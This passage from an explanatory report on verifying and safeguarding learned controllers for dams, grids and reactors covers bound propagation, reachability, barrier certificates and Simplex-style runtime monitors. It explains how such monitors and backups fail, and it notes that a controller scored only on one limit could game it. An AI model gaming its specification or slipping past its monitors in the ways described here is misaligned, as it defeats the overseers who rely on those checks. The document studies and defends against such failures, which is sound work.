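
A small model shows how the numbers get into such constraints. Take a reservoir with vertical sides and a surface of 1 square kilometre. A river brings in between 100 and 200 cubic metres of water a second, and the gates can release up to 300. The lowest point of the dam's crest is at 100 metres. One cubic metre a second of net inflow adds 3,600 cubic metres in an hour, which raises the water by 0.0036 metres:

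level an hour from now = level now + 0.0036 × (average inflow − average outflow)

The dam has two safety requirements:

- **Level limit:** the level is below 100 metres at every moment.
- **Ramp limit:** over any interval of T hours, the outflow rises by at most 100 × T cubic metres a second.

The level limit protects the dam, and the ramp limit gives people time to leave the river. Both apply at every moment, not on average. The ramp limit needs the words "any interval" because if it only compared the outflow at the start and end of each hour, a controller could add the whole 100 within a minute. Under the ramp limit, the increase at Cleveland Dam would have taken two and three-quarter hours.

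Suppose the level is 99.5 metres, with inflow and outflow both at 100, and the inflow jumps to 200. The water now rises by 0.36 metres an hour. If the controller raises the outflow steadily by r cubic metres a second per hour, it needs 100/r hours to match the inflow. The average excess inflow during that time is 50, so the water rises by another

0.0036 × 50 × 100/r = 18/r metres

At the fastest permitted rate, r = 100, this comes to 0.18 metres. The table shows what happens if the controller waits before it starts.

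| Delay before the gate starts to open | Peak level at the fastest permitted rate | Slowest rate that keeps the water from passing 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.68 m | 36 per hour |
| 30 minutes | 99.86 m | 56 per hour |
| 60 minutes | 100.04 m | 129 per hour |
| 75 minutes | 100.13 m | 360 per hour |

The controller must begin within about 53 minutes. For this starting level and flood, that number can replace C in the earlier table. If the controller waits an hour, it can save the dam only by breaking the ramp limit, and each further minute of delay makes the surge downstream worse.

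Opening the gates fully at the first sign of rain would lower the reservoir quickly, but it would also send an extra 200 cubic metres a second down the river almost at once. A controller trained or tested against the level limit alone could do this and still get a perfect score.

The two limits also rule out some situations in which neither is yet broken. At 99.9 metres with an outflow of 100, the reservoir would peak at 100.08 metres even if the controller responded immediately to the same flood. A safe controller must never let the reservoir reach such a state, and showing this for every permitted inflow requires a proof rather than a few worked cases.

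### Where the specification runs out

Neither limit sets a minimum level. A controller that holds the outflow at 200 complies with both, and when the inflow is 100 it lowers the reservoir by 8.6 metres a day. The limits therefore don't protect the supply of a town that drinks the water. An engineer would probably catch this omission in review, because the loss is obvious once someone asks who uses the reservoir. The loose pipes at Taum Sauk were harder to foresee. The earlier instruments had been anchored to the concrete, and a repair meant to reduce leakage introduced the hazard. Even a thorough analysis done before the repair could have missed it, so the owner has to repeat the analysis whenever the equipment changes.

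The range of inflows is an assumption too. If inflow reaches 350 cubic metres a second, the water rises by 0.18 metres an hour even with the gates fully open, so no command can keep it within the level limit for long.

A smaller flood can bring the two duties into conflict. Suppose the water is again at 99.5 metres with an outflow of 100, but the inflow jumps to 300. If the outflow rises at the permitted rate, the water peaks at 100.22 metres, even if the gate starts to move at once. To keep the water from passing 100 metres, the controller would have to raise the outflow by 144 an hour. The equations do not determine which limit should be broken, so someone has to decide beforehand.

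Whether it is safer to hold water back or release it depends partly on the dam. Hendron and colleagues estimate that the water at Taum Sauk rose at most about 0.2 metres above the lowest part of the wall, which was enough to destroy a steep embankment full of fine material. Cabin Creek, a better compacted dam of the same period in Colorado, also overflowed when too much water was pumped in, but it survived. The choice also depends on who is in the river and whether a siren would get them out. Metro Vancouver faced a similar choice days after the deaths. It had locked the spillway for the investigation, but North Shore News reported that, with heavy rain forecast, it had to reopen the spillway to keep both the lake and the river safe.

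Sensors pose a different problem because the limit applies to the actual water level, and the controller has only a reading. A designer can allow for the largest expected error. If the gauge may read up to 0.2 metres low, a reading of 99.5 metres could mean 99.7, and the 53 minutes shrink to 20. But the allowance is a guess. Staff at Taum Sauk corrected their readings by 0.12 metres on 27 September 2005, and eleven weeks later the remaining error was about ten times that correction. Averaging several sensors did not help because the same movement of the pipes affected them all.

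Comparing the level reading with the flow might have helped. Hendron and colleagues found that on the last evening the reading didn't change for about 12 minutes while two pumps were running, though the water should have risen by about 0.6 metres. A constraint can require an alarm for such a mismatch. In the example reservoir, an inflow of 200 and an outflow of 100 should raise the reading by 0.36 metres in an hour. If it doesn't move, either the gauge or one of the flow figures is wrong. The comparison can't show which, so the constraint also has to state what the controller does next. The controller could assume the higher level and open the gate at the permitted rate, but this wastes water whenever the gauge was right.

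## Proving that a learned controller stays within limits

The flood calculations above each cover one starting level and one inflow. A proof has to cover every starting level in a range and every inflow the river might bring, and there are infinitely many of both. Verification tools do this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If the whole range of possible levels stays below the dam's crest, then none of the starting levels and inflows covered can raise the water to the crest.

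A controller with a single neuron is enough to show how this works. Once an hour it reads the level of the example reservoir, sets

outflow = 100 × max(0, level − 97)

and holds that outflow until the next reading. The function max(0, z) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks. At 97 metres the gates are shut, at 98 they release 100 cubic metres a second, and at 100 they release 300, which is all they can. As before, the inflow is between 100 and 200. The level starts somewhere between 97 and 98 metres.

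### Bounds through a network

Bound propagation carries a range of inputs through a network one layer at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. To find the largest possible sum, the tool uses the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the smallest. The ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero, which gives an input range for the next layer. In the one-neuron controller, a level of 97 to 98 gives an outflow of 0 to 100.

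Ranges calculated like this are never too narrow, but they are often much too wide, because the tool doesn't track which values depend on the same input. Suppose two neurons pass on the same input, which is between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but the tool calculates a range from −1 to 1.

A tighter method keeps the bounds on each neuron as linear functions of the network's input. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) uses one such method, CROWN. It bounds every operation in the network with linear functions, combines these bounds across the network, and only then substitutes the range of possible inputs. Weighted sums are already linear, but a ReLU bends at zero. If the ReLU's input can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, CROWN encloses the function between two lines. The upper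 line joins the function's values at the two ends of the range, and the lower can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

The gap between the two lines is error, and it builds up from layer to layer. Tools reduce it by searching for better slopes, or by splitting the input range into pieces and bounding each one separately, a method called branch and bound. ReLU networks can be verified exactly, but the problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most tools therefore allow some error, but only on the side of caution. A sound tool may fail to prove that a safe network is safe, but it never declares an unsafe one safe.

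### Closed-loop reachability

Closed-loop reachability calculates what can happen to the reservoir over successive steps, which bounds on a single command can't show. The tool runs the range of current states through the network to get a range of commands. It then runs both ranges through the plant's equations, with every permitted disturbance, to get the range of next states. It compares this range with the limits and uses it as the starting range for the next step.

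If the tool treats level and outflow as separate ranges, it calculates the highest level after one hour from the highest starting level (98), the highest inflow (200) and the lowest outflow (0). The bound is then 98 + 0.0036 × 200 = 98.72 metres. This combination cannot occur, because the outflow is zero only when the level is at or below 97. But the tool carries the overestimated range into the next hour and overestimates again.

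| Hours from start | Upper bound with separate ranges | Upper bound with level and outflow linked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.00 m | 98.00 m |
| 1 | 98.72 m | 98.36 m |
| 2 | 99.44 m | 98.59 m |
| 3 | 100.16 m | 98.74 m |

At the third hour the separate ranges produce a false alarm. For the last column, put the controller's rule into the equation for the water. For any level between 97 and 100 metres:

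next level = 97 + 0.64 × (level − 97) + 0.0036 × inflow

Outflow now rises with the water level, so over an hour each metre above 97 shrinks to 0.64 metres, and the inflow adds between 0.36 and 0.72 metres. From 99 metres, the highest possible next level is 97 + 1.28 + 0.72 = 99. From 97 metres, the lowest is 97.36. Every level from 97 to 99 metres therefore leads to another level in that range an hour later. The same calculation applies every hour, so a reservoir that starts in the range never leaves it. Engineers call such a range an invariant set.

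Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use this test to prove safety over unlimited time. The set of states reachable at one step must lie inside the set from the step before, and no state reached so far may be unsafe. They also include the states that the system passes through between decisions, because even a ten-minute breach of a limit is a violation. In the reservoir, the level partway through an hour is a weighted average of the starting level and a level that the formula allows at the end, so it also stays between 97 and 99.

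Cutting the starting range into pieces would have improved the cruder method's bound too. With ten slices of 0.1 metres each, the bound after one hour falls from 98.72 to 98.40, but the method needs ten times the computation. That is manageable with one state variable, but a system with six, each cut into ten slices, would need a million boxes.

The proof covers only the level limit. This controller breaks the ramp limit, which allows the outflow to rise by at most 100 an hour, because it makes each change at once. With the water at 99.9 metres and an outflow of 100, it would immediately order an outflow of 290. Spreading each change evenly over the following hour would solve this in normal running. The level can't rise by more than 0.72 metres in an hour and the rule adds 100 per metre, so the outflow would rise by at most 72. But the level would then also depend on the outflow carried over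 from the previous hour, so the controller would need a new proof with two state variables.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Instead of following the system step by step, an engineer can propose a function of the state and have a tool check that it meets certain conditions. A barrier certificate B must meet three:

- **Start:** B is zero or less at every permitted starting state.
- **Separation:** B is above zero at every unsafe state.
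- **Step:** from any state where B is zero or less, every permitted disturbance leads to a next state where B is again zero or less.

For the reservoir, B = level − 99 works. The level starts at 98 or below, where B is at most −1, and water at the crest gives B = 1. The step condition holds between 97 and 99 metres by the calculation above. Below 97 metres the gates are shut, and an hour of the largest inflow brings the water to 97.72 at most. (If a limit can be broken between decisions, the step condition has to cover those moments as well.)

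A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target state. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else in some region, and it must decrease with every step that starts elsewhere in that region. If the inflow is a constant 150, the controller balances it at a water level of 98.5 metres, and V can be the distance from that level. Between 97 and 100 metres, this distance shrinks to 64 percent of its value each hour, so a gap of 1.5 metres falls to 0.16 metres in five hours.

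A controller that eventually settles the water level at its target could still let it go over the crest on the way. A Lyapunov function V rules this out only if the system starts in a band, such as all states with V below 1.5, that lies wholly within the limits. If the inflow keeps changing between 100 and 200, the level never settles and no V can fall at every step, but the barrier function still guarantees that the level stays within its limits. Barrier functions can also filter a controller's commands while it runs.

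Finding the function is the hard part. A page of algebra is enough for one neuron. For larger systems, researchers train a second neural network to act as B or V, then use bound propagation to check that it meets the conditions everywhere. If the check fails, the cause may be the controller, the certificate, or bounds that are too loose.

### What current tools can handle

Two yearly competitions show the state of the art. The first, VNN-COMP, tests networks in isolation by asking whether their outputs stay within given bounds for all inputs in a given range. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 3,618 separate problems. The networks had from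 about 100 to 138 million parameters, and the largest was an image classifier. The teams did not necessarily solve problems across this whole range.

One set of problems comes from power grid dispatch. Operators solve an "optimal power flow" problem, choosing generator outputs and voltages that meet demand at low cost without breaking physical limits. A neural network can learn to predict the solution, but its predictions are not guaranteed to stay within those limits. The benchmark's designers, at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, supplied nine networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs, which describe the load at each point of the grid.

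Each problem starts from a load pattern with a known good solution and lets the loads vary around it. The tool has to prove that the network's prediction never breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance. The limits apply to the balance of power at each junction, the flow on each line, the output of each generator and the voltages. Calculating these violations involves sines, cosines and squares, which are harder to bound than ReLUs, and four of the thirteen tools listed did not attempt this set of problems. A successful proof would still allow violations up to the tolerance, and it would cover only a single prediction, with no feedback from the grid.

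In the second competition, ARCH-COMP, the network controls a simulated machine in closed loop. The problems are much smaller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve benchmarks whose controllers have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. The table gives results for six tasks, with run times for the named tools.

| Task | State variables | Decisions covered | Result |
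|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance behind a car | 6 | 50 | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Hold a four-rotor drone at its target height | 12 | 50 | CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach 58 minutes; JuliaReach failed |
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 4 | 500 | CORA took 227 seconds, for a smaller range of starting states |
| Limit a spacecraft's speed while docking | 4 | 40 | Unsolved |
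| Steer a robot past an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | CORA took 412 seconds and CROWN-Reach 135; JuliaReach failed |
| The same, trained for robustness | 4 | 30 | CORA took 2.3 seconds, JuliaReach 7.6, CROWN-Reach 22 and immrax 33 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the size of the system. The docking task has simple equations and only four state variables, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and the tools again failed to complete the proof. The cart is hard because it needs a decision every 0.02 seconds, and each decision makes the computed bounds a little looser. JuliaReach could prove the drone safe only after shrinking the range of each starting position and speed by a factor of 100. The problems were the same as in 2025, and the results were also the same, with few exceptions.

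Most of the controllers described earlier are well beyond these limits. The molten-salt reactor controller made 2,250 decisions in a run. DeepThermal used 100 to 170 numbers to describe the state of a coal boiler, and the language model that positions control rods has 360 million parameters. The controller on the HL-3 tokamak set the coil voltages once every millisecond, so 50 decisions would cover only 50 milliseconds. An invariant set or a barrier avoids the limit on the number of decisions, but it still has to be found in all the state variables at once. A dam is a better candidate because its state may need only a few numbers and, with hourly decisions, 50 steps cover two days.

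The reliability of a proof also depends on the tool that produced it. VNN-COMP therefore deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one. The second-place tool, vibecheck, was built in two months with an AI coding assistant. An owner who wanted to use such a tool's result in a safety case would first have to show that the tool can be trusted.

### Training and repairing controllers so that a proof succeeds

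The robot results in the table suggest that a controller is easier to prove safe if its designers train it with the proof in mind. The robust version learned from sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the ordinary version.

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) builds the proof into training. The controller trains until a verifier can prove it safe for one step, then for two, and so on. The method stores states that come close to breaking a limit and keeps training the controller on them so that it stays safe over earlier steps as it learns later ones. If the verifier still can't prove safety from some starting states, the method trains additional controllers for those states.

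The method proved a car safe for 80 steps of lane-keeping, compared with at most 8 steps for five other methods of safe reinforcement learning. On a twelve-variable drone, it proved safety for 15 steps, compared with at most 4 for the others. In lane-keeping, the verified controller received a reward of 214, while the best of the others received 383, but on the other tasks it came much closer to the best or beat it. A proof for 80 steps does not cover any later steps. In tests, the controllers stayed safe for all 500 steps of every run, but this is empirical evidence rather than proof.

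Chaudhury and colleagues go further and train on the bounds alone, with no reward from the environment. Their score penalises reachable sets that touch an obstacle, miss the goal or grow large. Two controllers trained with large and small penalties on size steered a simulated vehicle in almost the same way, but the fast verifier gave much tighter bounds for the one trained with the large penalty. Another penalty encouraged the reachable sets to stop moving near the goal. In one run, the set at step 23 fell inside the set at step 22, which made the step 22 set invariant.

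The demonstrations are small, using networks with three hidden layers of at most 48 neurons and running for 20 to 24 steps in the two obstacle-avoidance tests. Chaudhury and colleagues point out that a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out, so training may still produce a controller that breaks the specification. The proof that a controller meets the specification comes from checking it after training.

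When that check fails, retraining may fix the fault but create another elsewhere. Blocking the final unsafe command often doesn't help, because the controller made its mistake earlier. For instance, if the example reservoir is at 99.9 metres with an outflow of 100 and the largest inflow arrives, no change in outflow within the ramp limit can keep the water level safe.

Kresse and colleagues repair controllers by working backwards from the failure. Their method applies to controllers that divide the possible states into cells and give one command for each cell. The verifier runs forward until it finds a set of states that could become unsafe, then searches for other commands that would keep that set safe. If there are none, it goes back one decision and tries again, looking one step further ahead. Finally, it combines all the changes and reruns the verification from the earliest step affected.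 The changes may conflict when combined because each cell can have only one command.

In a car-following task, the method repaired all five trained controllers and proved each of them safe for unlimited time. It took about 19 seconds per controller when given only the definition of a collision. None of the controllers trained further with another method had a perfect safety record, even in ordinary tests.

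The result of their second driving task is more ambiguous. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells, which took 42 seconds, was enough to obtain a proof. Kresse and colleagues say the changed cells may reflect either rare failures that the runs missed or looseness in their own bounds. In the second case, the repair would have altered a controller that was already safe. At a dam, an unnecessary change might waste some water, but an owner could well accept that in exchange for a proof. The method has so far handled only systems with few state variables, and its designers say larger ones are the main challenge.

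### Whether the proof describes the real plant

Proof is useful because it covers situations no test will reach. In Wu and colleagues' lane-keeping results, all five competing methods stayed safe when started from at least 99.9 percent of ten million sampled states, but none did so from all of them. A dam controller with a similar success rate could still fail in a dangerous flood. A sound verifier has to account for every such state, which a test would include only by chance.

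Critics answer that the verifier covers every state of a model, but the model may be wrong. Suppose the reservoir is again at 99 metres when a flood brings in 350 cubic metres a second. The level rises to 99.54 metres after one hour, 99.89 after two and 100.11 after three, which is above the crest. The algebra is still correct, but it holds only for inflows of up to 200. In general, the highest level the water can reach under this controller is 97 metres plus 1 metre for every 100 cubic metres a second of maximum inflow, so it reaches the crest at an inflow of 300. Somebody chose the limit of 200 based on their judgement about the river, and the verifier could not check it.

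Smaller differences in the model can also change the result. In the ARCH-COMP task of swinging a pendulum into a target range, three tools proved that the controller succeeds, while the fourth, immrax, found that it fails. Sasaki and colleagues explain that immrax assumes the controller reacts continuously, while the others assume that it holds each command for 0.05 seconds. Both results are correct under their own assumptions, but a proof that used the wrong assumption for a particular machine would not apply to that machine.

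Researchers sometimes simplify the plant to make a proof possible. Wu and colleagues assume that a known ReLU network describes the plant. One VNN-COMP benchmark replaces a drone's equations with a small network trained to imitate them. But in the Argonne reactor study, a controller that did well on a simplified model became unstable on the full physics simulator, and a proof on the simplified model would not have prevented that.

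The network in the proof differs slightly from the one in the control computer. According to Ladner and colleagues, many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result, so rounding can determine whether a case very close to a limit falls inside or outside it. This is probably the smallest problem for a dam, where an owner can add a centimetre of margin.

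The standard reply to the critics is to include the model's error in the proof. In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang (2020) train a network to predict how a system will move. They then compare its predictions with data held back from training to estimate a range for the error in each state variable. The verification assumes that the error takes the most harmful value in that range at every moment. If the controller fails this check, the method works backwards from the unsafe states to find which starting states are still safe.

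This is easy to do for the reservoir. If the predicted level can be wrong by up to e metres each hour, the ceiling rises from 99 to 99 + e/0.36 metres. An error of 0.05 metres gives a ceiling of 99.14 metres, and the proof still holds for any error below 0.36 metres. Nobody needs to know whether the error comes from a miscalibrated gate or a wrong estimate of the lake's area.

But the range of the error is estimated from data. Gupta and Hwang use existing techniques to calculate it and call the result a high-confidence bound, which means the error could still fall outside it. If the records contain no major flood, the errors measured on them are weak evidence of how the model behaves in one. Widening the range adds a safety margin, but if the range is wide enough, no controller can pass verification.

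The other reply is to monitor the assumptions while the plant runs. Each hour, software can compare the change in level with the range the model allows. In the flood above, water at 99 metres with an outflow of 200 can't rise under the model. It rises by 0.54 metres, so within the first hour the operator knows the proof no longer applies. Opening the gates fully at that point would break the ramp limit and delay the overflow by about an hour. That may be enough time to warn people downstream, but it won't save the dam if the flood continues.

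Some broken assumptions would not trigger such an alarm. If the gauge reads low by a constant amount, the controller releases too little water, and the ceiling on the water level rises by the same amount. With the error of 1.3 metres at Taum Sauk, the level could reach 100.3 metres. The hourly changes in the reading would still match the model, because a constant error cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the next. Only a second instrument that measures the level in some other way would reveal the error.

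## Independent safeguards that override the controller

A proof completed before a controller enters service rests on assumptions that may fail later, so runtime assurance adds protection while the plant runs. A monitor checks what the learned controller is about to do and switches control to a simpler, trusted controller before the plant can violate a limit. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the trusted controller, and can retrain the learned controller without repeating the verification.

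F-16 fighter aircraft carry software called Auto GCAS that can override the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 on which the untrusted controller was a student pilot, who passed out in a tight turn. When the aircraft dived, Auto GCAS predicted that it would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

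### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a common design for runtime assurance. The learned controller proposes a command, and a trusted backup controller computes its own. A monitor reads the state of the plant, and a switching rule determines which command reaches the equipment. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a process-control design that was then about 20 years old. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it ran.

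The switching rule is the hard part, and engineers have to design a new one for each plant. Checking only whether the plant is within its limits is not enough, because it may already be too late to keep it there, as with the example reservoir at 99.9 metres when a flood arrives.

A state is recoverable if the backup could take over there and keep the plant within its limits from then on. At each check, the monitor predicts where the proposed command would take the plant by the next check. If the plant would stay within its limits until then and end in a recoverable state, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

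If the plant starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it in one, because every command that passes the check leads to another recoverable state, and so does every command from the backup. This proof does not depend on how the learned controller works.

Engineers can compute a set of recoverable states beforehand, for instance with a barrier certificate. This makes the check quick, but the set usually leaves out many recoverable states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup from the predicted state at every check, which takes more computing and relies on an accurate forecast. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can replace prior verification of the backup. If the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the system follows the last plan that passed.

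### A switching level for the reservoir

We can calculate the worst case for the example reservoir's level limit without assuming anything about the learned controller. In that case, the controller shuts the gates while the inflow is at its maximum of 200 cubic metres a second, and the water rises by 0.0036 × 200 = 0.72 metres an hour.

The backup follows a simple rule. It raises the outflow by 100 an hour, the most that the ramp limit allows, until it matches the inflow. From shut gates this takes two hours, during which the inflow exceeds the outflow by 100 on average. The water therefore rises by another

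0.0036 × 100 × 2 = 0.72 metres

so the backup has to start at 99.28 metres or lower. But the monitor can act only when it makes a check. If it checks hourly and finds the water just below the switching level, the learned controller keeps the gates for another hour, and the water may rise by 0.72 metres in that time. The switching level is then 100 − 0.72 − 0.72 = 98.56 metres.

| Time between checks | Possible rise before the next check | Rise while the backup opens the gates | Switching level | Storage given up |
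|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.72 m | 0.72 m | 98.56 m | 1.44 million m³ |
| 10 minutes | 0.12 m | 0.72 m | 99.16 m | 0.84 million m³ |
| 1 minute | 0.012 m | 0.72 m | 99.27 m | 0.73 million m³ |

In the worst case, these levels let the water rise exactly to the crest, so an owner would lower them further to allow for waves and gauge error.

The last column shows what the owner gives up by not trusting the controller. The reservoir can still fill above the switching level in a flood, but the learned controller can't store water there to generate electricity later. With hourly checks, the owner gives up room for two hours of the largest inflow, or 48 percent of the storage between 97 and 100 metres, the range over which the one-neuron controller worked. With checks every minute, the loss is 24 percent. Checking even more often would gain only about a centimetre, because the rest of the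 loss comes from the ramp limit. If sirens could clear the river quickly enough for the owner to double the permitted ramp rate, the backup would need one hour instead of two and the owner would recover 0.36 metres.

A switching level protects the dam but not the people downstream. A faulty controller could suddenly open the gates fully at 98 metres, where the monitor would not intervene. The ramp limit therefore needs its own device between both controllers and the gates, which Cleveland Dam lacked, to slow the gates if either controller commands them to open too fast.

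The monitor can also be less pessimistic if it examines the proposed command. Suppose the controller may issue one command an hour, and asks for an outflow q that is no higher than the present one. The water may rise by 0.0036 × (200 − q) metres in the hour, and then by 0.000018 × (200 − q)² while the backup opens the gates. The command is safe if

level + 0.0036 × (200 − q) + 0.000018 × (200 − q)² ≤ 100

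With the gates shut, this again gives a limit of 98.56 metres, but with an outflow of 100 the controller can keep control up to 99.46 metres. The higher limit is safe only if the gates hold the approved position for the whole hour. If the controller can send them another command before the next check, the safe limit is 98.56 metres.

### Shields, filters and trips

Simplex takes control away from the learned controller. An action shield replaces an unsafe command with an approved one, but the learned controller still makes the next decision. A safety filter changes the command only as much as needed to keep the plant safe. A conventional protection system responds only to measurements, not to commands. Suppose the water is at 99.46 metres, the gates are releasing 150, and the learned controller commands a cut to 60. By the formula above, the water could then reach 100.32 metres.

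| Safeguard | Response | Outflow |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The backup takes over and opens the gates at the permitted rate | Rises from 150 to 200 |
| Action shield | Rejects the command and leaves the gates where they are | Stays at 150 |
| Safety filter | Substitutes the safe outflow closest to the one requested | Falls to 100 |
| Protection system | Does nothing until the water reaches a high mark, then opens an emergency gate | Falls to 60 |

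Of all the commands that meet a safety condition, a filter sends the equipment the command u that minimises (u − u*)², where u* is the proposed command. The usual condition caps the rate at which the plant may approach a limit at a fixed factor times the remaining margin. If the factor is 0.5 per hour, water 0.4 metres below its limit may rise by at most 0.2 metres an hour, and water 0.1 metres below it by at most 0.05. A larger factor lets the controller work closer to the limit but makes the filter intervene more abruptly.

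The filter preserves the most of the learned controller's intended action, but has to solve this problem in every control period. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that for some machines the calculation may not finish in time, or may have no solution when constraints conflict. They prefer Simplex for small control computers. On their test robot, the switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. They also consider blending, which mixes the two controllers' commands in proportions that change near a limit. Blending is smoother than switching but harder to prove safe, since conflicting commands can cancel out.

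Shields are often used during training, where failures have mild consequences. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the shield works only inside a set of states that has passed a safety test. If the system leaves that set, the software ends the run or resets it. A real dam cannot be reset this way, so the shield at a real plant needs a backup for states outside the set.

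Protection systems are the crudest of the four, since they usually stop production instead of correcting it. But they work without predicting what a command will do, and they respond to dangers that no command caused, such as a stuck valve. Runtime assurance should therefore sit above the protection system, not replace it.

### Tests in energy systems

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) puts a Simplex monitor around a neural network that controls the voltage from solar panels. The test used a microgrid, a small local grid, in a real-time simulator that the power industry uses. The voltage had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts. The backup was a conventional droop controller with a barrier certificate. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicted how far the voltage would be from the barrier after the next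 step. It switched to the backup if that distance was no greater than the largest possible prediction error.

Across 100 runs in each of three microgrid configurations, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 to 116 for the backup, and the monitor never intervened. Damare and colleagues then searched for small changes to the network's inputs that would make it issue a dangerous command. Starting from 100,000 states in each configuration, they found eight, six and five such changes. All 19 made the network break the voltage limit when it ran alone, but none did when the monitor was active.

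They also measured how early the monitor switches, using a deliberately bad controller that kept pushing the voltage up. On average, the monitor switched after 127.4 steps, about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have exceeded its limit at 130.2 steps. The voltage at the switch averaged 492.1 volts, just under the limit of 494.4. The monitor therefore gives up little performance, but the guarantee covers a model without noise, and each run lasted ten seconds.

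A grid experiment was less successful. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) used a shield that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed 98 percent of its limit. When the shield rejects an action, the controller does nothing. The tests ran for up to 200 steps on a small simulated grid, with a line forced out of service.

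| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% of limit | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped the grid survive longer but did not prevent overloads, probably because doing nothing after a line fails can itself overload the remaining lines, so the shield had no safe fallback. The two-level controller, which chose from a predefined set of switching actions, rarely needed the shield. On a larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps, including the one without a shield, so that test gives no evidence of a benefit. Malik's preprint still has a placeholder for its charts and describes what happens after a rejection in two different ways, so its numbers need independent confirmation.

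The rule-based backup in the Darmstadt heating network was a simple form of Simplex used on real equipment, although a heating network can tolerate control errors that last a few minutes.

### How safeguards fail

A monitor that reads the same gauge as the controller has the same measurement errors. With the 1.3-metre error from Taum Sauk, a monitor set to switch at 99.27 metres in the example reservoir would not switch until the true level was 100.57 metres, when water would already be pouring over the dam. A second monitor on the same gauge would switch just as late.

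Even a small share of such common-cause failures can make two safeguards much more likely to fail together. Suppose a monitor and a high-water trip each fail on one demand in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in 10,000. If 5 percent of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, they fail together on about one demand in 1,700. Improving either safeguard on its own does little to reduce this rate. The owner has to remove what they share, by giving the trip a different type of gauge and its own power supply and gate motor.

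The backup can also rely on a wrong model. If a worn hoist opens the gates at half the expected speed, the outflow takes four hours to reach 200, and the water peaks at 100.72 metres even though the monitor switched to the backup on time. An inflow of 250 would raise the water to 100.41 metres, even if the backup kept opening the gates until outflow matched inflow. Simulated tests can hide this problem. Malik's shield made its predictions with the same simulator that simulated the grid in the test, an advantage that no real grid operator has.

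Late switching has much the same effect. With hourly checks, a single missed check can add 0.72 metres. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a regular signal from the monitor. If the signal stops, the backup starts. In the microgrid test, commands from the neural network took 4.34 milliseconds to make a round trip over the internet, longer than the control period. But the monitor and the backup ran inside the simulator, beside the equipment they controlled, so the slow connection did not delay the switch.

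Hobbs and colleagues also recommend checking that incoming data are plausible. Auto GCAS does not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a pull-up based on a false attitude reading could fly the aircraft into the ground. The pilot remains in control in that case, but an unattended dam has no operator present to take over.

Control may switch back and forth rapidly near the switching level. Suppose the learned controller regains the gates as soon as the water drops below 99.27 metres, and shuts them again. The backup has to take over again within minutes, and the river downstream falls and rises with every cycle. Setting a lower level for switching back prevents this. But if control returns only at 98.5 metres and the inflow is still 200, the water takes more than four hours to fall from the crest to that level with the gates fully open. Some systems latch instead, so the backup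 stays in control until a separate condition is met or a person releases it.

Damare and colleagues made the wait adjustable with a rule that returns control to the neural network when the voltage is likely to stay safe for at least m further steps. In one configuration, raising m from 2 to 4 lengthened the backup's average turn from 7 steps to 16. They used these turns to retrain the neural network, which remained vulnerable to some of the harmful inputs when m was 2 but to none of them when m was 3 or 4.

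Experts disagree about whether filters avoid abrupt switching, as they are meant to. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a filter's output varies smoothly, which eliminates chatter. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as one of the faults of filters, because small fluctuations near a limit turn the constraint on and off. Both may be right, since a filter whose equations give a smooth output can still chatter with a noisy sensor and a finite control period. An owner would have to test the filter on the actual gate motor.

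### When the safe state does harm

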